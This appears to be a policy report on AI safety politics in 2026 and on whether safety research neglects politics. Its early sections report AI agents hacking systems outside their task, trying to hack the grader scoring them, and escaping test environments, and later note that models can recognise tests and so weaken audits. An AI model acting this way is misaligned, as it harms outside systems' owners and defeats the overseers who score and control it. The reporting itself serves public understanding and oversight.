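The incident with the greatest political effect involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the grader that scored their work. In his account, agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed.

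Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about an equally misaligned but more capable swarm. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, prompted by a competitor's accident, but he did not exempt his own company. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

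Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which models had got beyond their test environments. By early August three rival companies had reported incidents, which probably mattered because a single break-in could have been blamed on one company's carelessness. Kingdon thought that one shocking event seldom changes policy unless it confirms an existing worry or similar events follow.

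Because the damage was small, the alarm depended heavily on how insiders judged it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September in protest at risks he considered reckless. A senior safety researcher at the company put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at 10%. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), The New York Times reported later that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

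### From the employees' letter to the call for a slowdown

The employees published their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask for an immediate halt. Some of the tools, such as ways to check that a rival is not secretly training a more powerful model, would need research. Of the year's main appeals, this came closest to asking the government for safety research.

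Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September. He gave the Hugging Face incident as one reason for slowing down. The other was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
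2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify compliance.

Amodei argues for slowing down largely because it would give researchers more time to study the dangers. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

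A slowdown could raise the priority of safety research without a larger budget, because researchers would have fewer new capabilities to catch up with each year. This works only if companies use the time for safety. Amodei called his plan part of a push to "redouble" Anthropic's safety and alignment efforts, but redoubled effort is much harder to check than a specific number of staff or share of computing power.

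Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). ABC News reported that Altman also slowed some of OpenAI's development that month, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". A slowdown based on public statements is unlikely to last unless each company can see that its rivals have slowed, so the outside evaluators are the most practical part of Amodei's plan.

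### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The company leaders were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control and audit, but it set no dates.

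Trump's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December, after the task force met the AI companies.

| Layer | What it is for | What each company agreed to do, and by when |
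|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use; stop models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
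| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The company also writes those standards itself, so the auditor may be judging it by its own rules. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

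The team requirement will affect some companies more than others. OpenAI already had the largest safety staff in Mentat's count and may only need to change some employees' titles. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had almost no safety staff and might have to hire. But the accord requires people who check safeguards, and a company could comply without employing anyone to invent better ones.

The promise to monitor alignment during training could create more demand for research, because nobody can yet do this reliably. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so an honest auditor might have to report that part of a company's controls cannot be verified. The company would then have a reason to pay for better methods. Or it could announce that it had used the best tests available and carry on, since the accord provides no money for research.

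The accord is voluntary, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Companies may still feel pressure to keep a voluntary promise to a president, and Anthropic had learned in February how much harm an angry administration can do. But Trump opposed new safety rules, so the companies had little reason to expect him to punish a slow or superficial audit.

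### The channel between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, though the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement called it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use its term.

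The summit added fairly little to what officials had already arranged. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during recent trade talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had also announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

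An incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If AI agents from a Chinese company escaped during a test and attacked American hospitals, the US government might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning from Beijing could stop Washington from retaliating. For the channel to work, both sides need to know what counts as an incident and who will answer. As late as 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

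Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to offering something for safety research when he said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The exchange would spread existing testing methods but would not fund new ones. It would also require some openness from a US administration that had kept its own testing framework secret.

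Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether the session planned for that month took place.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government was willing to accept limits on its own AI development. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump still put preserving America's lead first. Verification is another obstacle, and keeping American controls on chip exports, as Amodei wants, would not make Chinese officials more willing to admit inspectors.

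Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). He saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. Under Downs's theory, this matters because a standing group of officials is more likely than a summit statement to survive a loss of public interest.

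### Why Congress passed nothing

The call for a slowdown came at a bad time for legislation because the House planned to leave Washington at the end of the following week and return in early November, after the midterm elections. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. They wrote that people might reasonably disagree about exactly how to regulate AI, but not about whether Congress needed to act. In Kingdon's terms, they had a problem but no agreed proposal. VandeHei and Allen reported that Congress had passed no new law by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

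Congress had one modest proposal ready, a bill to establish CAISI in law that a House committee had approved in June. Despite the crisis, the bill did not move quickly in September, probably because the president did not want new rules and members were about to campaign. CAISI's budget also did not change.

A larger law would also have to settle whether states may keep their own AI rules. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. But Obernolte and Trahan's bipartisan draft, the bill most likely to bring federal regulation, would override many state laws, so a company that sincerely wants federal regulation could still oppose it.

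### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require frontier companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block dangerous training or releases, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. For that limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

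Anthropic immediately adopted a much weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

Whether these waits would give researchers enough time depends on how many generations of models remain before AI becomes critically dangerous. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there might be six once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the 60- to 90-day waits in the proposed law would total roughly 12 to 18 months. The law could therefore provide much of the extra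 year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can continue its capability research with older models during each wait.

The six-week delay is a larger concession than a single 14-day wait, and it frees computing power that Anthropic would have used for training. Safety researchers gain time either way, but they gain computing power only if the company gives it to them instead of using it to serve customers. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

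Other companies also asked for limits that day. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before going further. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. A few days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Some employees wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

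### Where new money appeared

Britain's October funding increase for UK AISI is the best candidate for new public research money prompted by the incidents, though they were only one of several possible reasons for it. Britain had everything Kingdon's theory requires: an institute that could use the money, a spending announcement that could include it, and ministers who liked the idea.

Philanthropic funding also grew quickly. Coefficient Giving committed an unusually large sum to safety in August, soon after the Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter. The incidents might have sped up some grants, but they could not have started the rise, which began a year before them.

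Public interest had not clearly begun to fade by early December. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that in October lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI company leaders and seeing them as a political liability. Irritation with executives is different from boredom with the danger, so this need not have been the start of the decline Downs described, and the November proposals brought the subject back within weeks. Downs's cycle can also take years, and the alarm was only a few months old.

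### Whether the response was enough

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, but revised that to 85 after reading the second essay. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car. His comparison assumes that the edge could be anywhere. Amodei is counting on the danger rising gradually and researchers being able to measure it, in which case slowing down gives them time to find the edge. But models can recognise tests, which makes that measurement less dependable and strengthens Häggström's case.

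Mowshowitz supports legislation but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He objects to Amodei's claim that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. He argues that Anthropic, by racing to stay ahead, encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes the company's record justifies the strategy overall.

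David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules but small developers cannot. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that brings in $10 million. This is a good argument against applying the rules to everyone, but a much weaker one against Amodei's proposal, which covers only frontier companies. A compulsory wait would also be a poor way to protect the leading companies, because it would give their followers time to catch up.

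Exempting small developers answers Sacks's objection but does not address the danger that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. Safety advocates have long warned of this danger, as VandeHei and Allen note.

Suspicion of the companies can also support stronger rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks fears that the companies will write rules too expensive for their competitors. Someone who shares Noah's suspicion might instead fear that the companies will go easy on themselves, and could raise the same objection to the accord's internal standards.

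Amodei and Sacks both welcomed the White House accord, for opposite reasons. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", because he wants a law to follow. Sacks, who opposes such a law, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord could still help Amodei's side if another accident creates a new chance to pass one. By then the companies would have written standards and auditors would have tried to apply them, so Congress would have a proposal ready to adopt, although the companies would have written the first draft of their own regulation.

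## The argument that safety research is cut off from politics

If another accident persuades Congress to write a safety law, legislators will want advice from people who understand frontier models and do not sell them. Safety researchers are the obvious candidates. But critics, including several who work in the field, think safety researchers have neglected politics. The criticism usually runs three claims together:

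- Researchers ignore how companies, governments and users will apply their results.
- The field is socially and institutionally closed, so its members mostly hire, fund and read one another.
- Its theories treat AI risk as a fault in a machine and leave out power and conflict between people.

Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a researcher could have many contacts in government and never ask who will use a new technique, or work alone and think about that question often.

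### Whether a technique can be safe whoever uses it

Many technical researchers would like to find a topic that is certain to help humanity, so that they can leave company ethics and geopolitics to someone else. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no such topic exists. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has followed debates about AI and human extinction for some 15 years, reasons roughly as follows:

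1. People can misuse any technical advance in safety, so its effect depends on who gets it and what they do with it.
2. Advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development. A company that can make a model do what people want ships products sooner and gets better tools for its own programmers.
3. Faster development can make people less safe. (Critch allows that it sometimes makes them safer, for instance if slow progress would leave a stockpile of computing power that a later AI could suddenly exploit.)
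4. Nobody can therefore tell whether a technique will help by studying the technique alone. A researcher also needs a "social model", meaning an account of which people, companies and governments will use the result, and for what.

Critch gives three examples. An obedient AI can help its user write the code for an unsafe one. Interpretability helps developers understand their models and so build the next ones faster. A truthful AI gives true answers even to someone building something dangerous. In a worse case, a dictator who wants police that never refuse an order would find a perfectly obedient AI very useful.

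People can misuse almost any knowledge, so the fact that they can misuse any safety technique proves little. A technique is worth developing if it prevents more harm than its misuse causes. Suppose AI that escapes human control has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new method of making AI obey cuts this to 5%, but gives a would-be dictator a 5% chance of seizing power permanently. The total danger falls from 20% to about 10%, so the research is worth doing. If the dictator's chance were 25%, the method would increase the total danger. Researchers who never think about dictators in effect assume that the dictator's chance is small, which may be correct, but Critch is right that it is an assumption about politics.

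David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks partial success at alignment could be more dangerous than failure. He calls this the "ditch of danger" in a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy. If an AI agent ruined one task in ten, few businesses would use it. If researchers cut that to one in 100,000, businesses might give it ten million tasks a day, and it would ruin 100 of them.

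The company that deploys such a system keeps the profit but bears only part of the risk. Krueger imagines a company earning $1 billion from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that chance is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths, and almost all of that harm would fall on people outside the company. This is a reason to regulate deployment until researchers solve the problem, but not to stop alignment research, since solving it requires further progress.

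### How human feedback helped to launch ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of a safety technique that can speed up deployment. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) traces its history. Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before becoming an independent researcher and a sharp internal critic of the field.

Alignment researchers at OpenAI wanted to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They tried a method for this in toy environments and then on language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred a small InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT drew on that work and, as Ngo understands it, on much of the code of WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Some alignment researchers had joined the WebGPT project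 because they thought a model with access to sources would be more honest. ChatGPT's success then brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has defended it. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversation instead. He also argues that without the method, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. Ngo is unconvinced and cites the InstructGPT result and Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which by his account lacked this training and behaved erratically.

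Several readers of Ngo's retrospective objected that nobody can know what would have happened without the alignment researchers. One thought capability was easier to advance than alignment, so it's unclear that a better route was available. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to make its models follow instructions, and someone there would probably have found a way. The episode supports Critch's claim that alignment work speeds up products, but we can't tell from it by how much.

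It also complicates Critch's remedy, because researchers can have a detailed social model and still fool themselves. The researchers Ngo criticizes did think about the consequences of their work. Some argued that safety research needed stronger AI models, others that rivals would build them anyway, and others that progress now would prevent a sudden jump later. Ngo complains that such forecasts are easy to make and hard to check, so people chose the ones that justified what they already wanted to do.

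### How closed the field is

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers. They presented the results at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists partly to bring the two groups together.

The researchers started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. They scored each remaining paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Finally, they mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690, who had written at least two of these papers.

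The finding that about 83% of links stay inside one camp comes from this map. Safety and ethics researchers were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors than they would be if the labels were random. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

The gap is real, but Roytburg and Miller's word for it, "schism", is too strong. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. The 83% figure seems to leave these people out or assign each of them to a side. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and these combine to give 83% if every link involves only people from those two camps.

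They also call the connections between the safety and ethics camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 53% when the camp labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general and has little to do with a quarrel between the camps.

Co-authorship is only indirect evidence about politics, since a safety researcher who never writes with an ethicist may still advise a government. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* looks at social ties more directly, describing researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and date within the same small circles. Most of their funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many researchers publish on LessWrong and its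 offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership.

AI companies also close off research by restricting what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Colleagues avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Safety researchers are unlikely to fix this by building more relationships.

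A closed group may put too much effort into its favourite ideas. Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover existing methods. A narrow group can also overlook harms that its members don't suffer. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of engineers who designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, which left women more likely to die in crashes.

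Insiders are aware of the problem. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2024 survey in which 17 prominent safety experts, asked about the field's mistakes, mainly complained of overly theoretical argument and insularity.

One reasonable defence of insularity is that it saves time. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then a new model may have replaced the one it describes. An employer can also hire a trusted acquaintance without weeks of checks. Insularity therefore makes sense for a small team that has to test a model within days, but it is less helpful when the team has to persuade a legislator who has never heard of them.

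The field's social ties also reach into government. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where the testing organisation METR began, and later became head of safety at CAISI. Such ties fit poorly with the claim that safety research is cut off from politics, though a critic can still call them a closed circle.

### Whether the theories leave out power

Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) objects that talk of AI safety "frames achieving it as a purely technical process". The 2023 *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* had already called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate.

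*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the engineering case for this view, based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In her tradition, safety is a property of a whole system, including the users, the managers and the institutions around them. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends the right drug doses in tests, but the hospital then cuts its nursing staff and the remaining nurses approve every recommendation without reading it. Retraining the model would not fix that problem, so somebody has to study the hospital as well.

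The criticism fits much of the technical agenda. Roytburg and Miller recount that an influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, organised the field around five problems: harmful side effects, systems that cheat to get their reward, human oversight of complex tasks, safe exploration, and reliability in unfamiliar conditions. All five concern how a system behaves, not who owns it or what they want it for.

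The argument fits the wider field much less well. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between hostile AI teams in 2013, three years before that agenda appeared. Such models usually leave out the politics inside each competitor. They treat a country as a single player with one aim, so they can't represent a president who cancels a predecessor's order, or an official who privately delays an AI model while publicly opposing regulation. Events like these changed American safety policy between 2023 and 2026.

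In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) similarly complains that the field has considered the long-term future of AI more seriously than the next 20 years of politics. He offers a theory in which technology rewards exceptional talent while bureaucracy slows everything else down, but he tells his audience not to believe it and says he wants someone to produce a better one.

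Better theories of power would not end safety research's dispute with AI ethics, because the dispute is partly about facts. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how each side caricatures the other and finds considerable common ground. Both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. But one of their deepest differences is over how likely uncontrollable AI agents are. People on the safety side think they are a serious possibility, while people on the ethics side think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

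### Why seeking influence can backfire

Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) starts from the observation that the safety field already pursues influence unusually hard, whereas the criticism so far implies that safety researchers should do more politics. Ngo calls the field "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek positions in governments and companies, prefer job candidates who share their worries, and try to keep some research and model weights secret.

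Ngo argues that outsiders can't see a movement's motives, so they judge it by how its success would change the balance of power. When it appears to be gaining control, they resist, even if its arguments are good. His examples are criticism of billionaire donors, conspiratorial journalism and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He also expects the contest to get harder, because people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in as control of AI becomes more valuable.

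There is some evidence for this. David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" is the reaction Ngo describes, and by April 2026 the pro-AI campaign network Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million. But the investors and executives behind that network have money at stake and would probably oppose regulation even if its supporters were poor, modest and unconnected. A commenter on the essay later argued that American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent enough, so more tactful advocacy would not have prevented the polarisation.

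More money could make the backlash worse. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a Washington safety lobby made up of a handful of groups that share "a narrow strand of tactical thinking". He warns that new donations will be easy to notice and attack if they flow through so few groups. High-profile spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

If Ngo and Leicht are right, telling safety researchers to pay more attention to politics is incomplete advice. A researcher who followed it by joining the same few organisations and lobbying for the same few bills might achieve less despite being more politically active.

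### The case for leaving politics to specialists

A field can engage with politics without every researcher doing so. If all 600 technical staff in the 2025 count spent a fifth of their time on politics, the field would lose the equivalent of 120 researchers to lobbying, at which they would be amateurs. Most of them would be more useful finding out whether a model is lying. The weakness of this argument is that specialists have to talk to each other. Policy staff need to know which tests work before they ask Congress to require them, and researchers need to know which tests Congress might require.

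Technical results can also outlast governments. A reliable way to detect deception would be useful to an American president or British prime minister from either main party. This reply has some support, since a Labour government launched the Alignment Project and the Trump administration launched AI Forge. But a method useful to every government would also help bad ones, including those that censor chatbots.

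*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026) accepts that "AI safety is politics" but warns against taking up unrelated causes. Its example is an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, founds an institute to deflect it, and spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would wonder how worried she really was. The essay recommends that safety organisations stay formally nonpartisan and cultivate supporters in both parties, and that their public figures keep other opinions to themselves.

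The essay's main example is climate change, which became a partisan issue despite a message that should have appealed to everyone. The essay blames both undisciplined activists and industries that spent decades and billions presenting the issue as left-wing. If the industries did most of the damage, activists' silence about zoning would have helped only a little. But the advice is very easy to follow, and the House Science Committee's unanimous vote to establish CAISI in law suggests there is still bipartisan support to protect.

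Some readers disagreed from the left. One argued that wariness of left-wing politics had made safety-minded people too trusting of commercial motives, so they joined AI companies when they should have opposed them. That reader would presumably see bipartisanship as part of the problem.

### What staffing, money and papers show

Staff numbers rule out the broadest version of the argument. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the 1,100 total, puts nearly half the field in non-technical work. It estimates that the number of non-technical staff has grown by about 30% a year, compared with 21% for technical staff. About 80 of the non-technical staff work at nine advocacy organisations.

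The definition is broad enough to include 85 people at the European AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI, and 30 at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, even though AI Now's researchers are among the safety field's critics. Excluding those five organizations leaves about 385 people, which is still a lot for a field said to ignore politics.

The same lists give some support to a narrower criticism. Most technical researchers seem to work in places where nobody has the job of thinking about politics. Only six organisations appear in both the technical and the non-technical list: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There must be more that employ both kinds of staff, since Anthropic has policy staff but appears only as a technical employer.

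Safety funders, like safety staff, are involved in politics. Coefficient Giving has funded both technical research and think tanks that influenced American chip policy, and other safety donors have spent money on elections. The concentration of funding supports the claim that the field is closed, but not that it is apolitical.

The field appears to be becoming less closed. The share of safety papers at leading conferences linked to a known safety organisation or funder fell from over half in 2019 to about 16% in 2026. Most people now writing safety papers are therefore probably outside the small circle that Transformer describes, though that circle still has much of the influence over grants and policy. Papers that mix safety and ethics remain uncommon, making up 9.5% of Roytburg and Miller's collection.

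The criticism that survives these tests is that a small, closely connected group does most of the field's political work, at some distance from most of its technical researchers. *Have we already lost?* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Its author, who helped write the original proposal for company safety frameworks, recalls that the field did have political plans in 2024. The essay describes how those plans failed as companies weakened their voluntary promises and a new American administration opposed or reversed much of what the field had counted as progress. With more kinds of allies, the movement might have had other options.

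The same essay claims that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so that the community hardly exists outside the company. Readers disputed this, and in the 2025 count Anthropic had only 40 of about 600 technical staff. That count is old, probably too low for Anthropic, and doesn't measure skill. If the claim is even half true, many of the people best able to advise a government on AI companies work for an AI company.

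### Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Critch asks researchers to think through who will use their results, but admits there is no method for doing this. Ngo's history of human feedback suggests that researchers should at least show their forecasts to someone with no stake in the project. He also wants colleagues to hold leaders publicly accountable when the leaders' work has the opposite effect of what they promised. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* doubts that this would have worked, because the people who shared Ngo's concerns may have been too few to win a fight inside any company.

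Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share tests, conferences and methods. A joint test might check both whether a model resists manipulation and whether it treats different groups fairly. They also suggest conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together. They offer no evidence that such sessions change what people work on afterwards, and they note that IASEAI itself still tends to sort papers into separate tracks.

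Ngo's remedy for backlash is to seek legitimacy and competence. He uses "legitimacy" to mean work that informs the public or stops anyone, including safety advocates, from gaining too much control. He uses "competence" to mean supporting officials who respond sensibly to confusing situations, even if they aren't yet worried about AI. In the talk he published in 2025, he also said that people who act on this scale need good character. One person who replied to the talk pointed out that "be virtuous" does not tell anyone what to do.

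*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to Ngo's retrospective, proposes dividing the field into intellectual, political and financial arms. The intellectual arm would develop ideas, and the others would promote them to legislators, insurers and investors. It also recommends learning from people who have regulated nuclear power, biotechnology and financial risk. The division would keep the benefits of specialisation, but the staffing lists suggest that the field is already divided roughly this way, and getting the arms to work together is harder than separating them.

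Others want a mass movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. In this view, safety advocates should join forces with people worried about jobs, children and data centres. Leicht objects that such a movement would soon drop extinction risk from its demands. A 2025 poll found that extinction risk was already the public's lowest-ranked concern about AI. Either side could cite this result, since safety advocates may need allies to advance such an unpopular concern, but those allies may well neglect it.

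Public campaigning also has risks that researchers are not used to managing. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

The most concrete results come from direct lobbying. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Others in the field had advised the group to talk about less alarming subjects. The result shows that politicians will listen to warnings about extinction. But lawmakers risk very little by signing a statement. When the White House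 interrupted UK AISI's testing that September, Britain still had no law that let the institute demand access to a model.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies against a comparison group. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to explain AI risk, told Transformer that people in the field seldom try anything without proof that it works. For political work, they will have to produce that proof themselves. ControlAI could do this fairly easily by briefing a randomly chosen half of the lawmakers on its list first and comparing how the two halves speak and vote over the following months.
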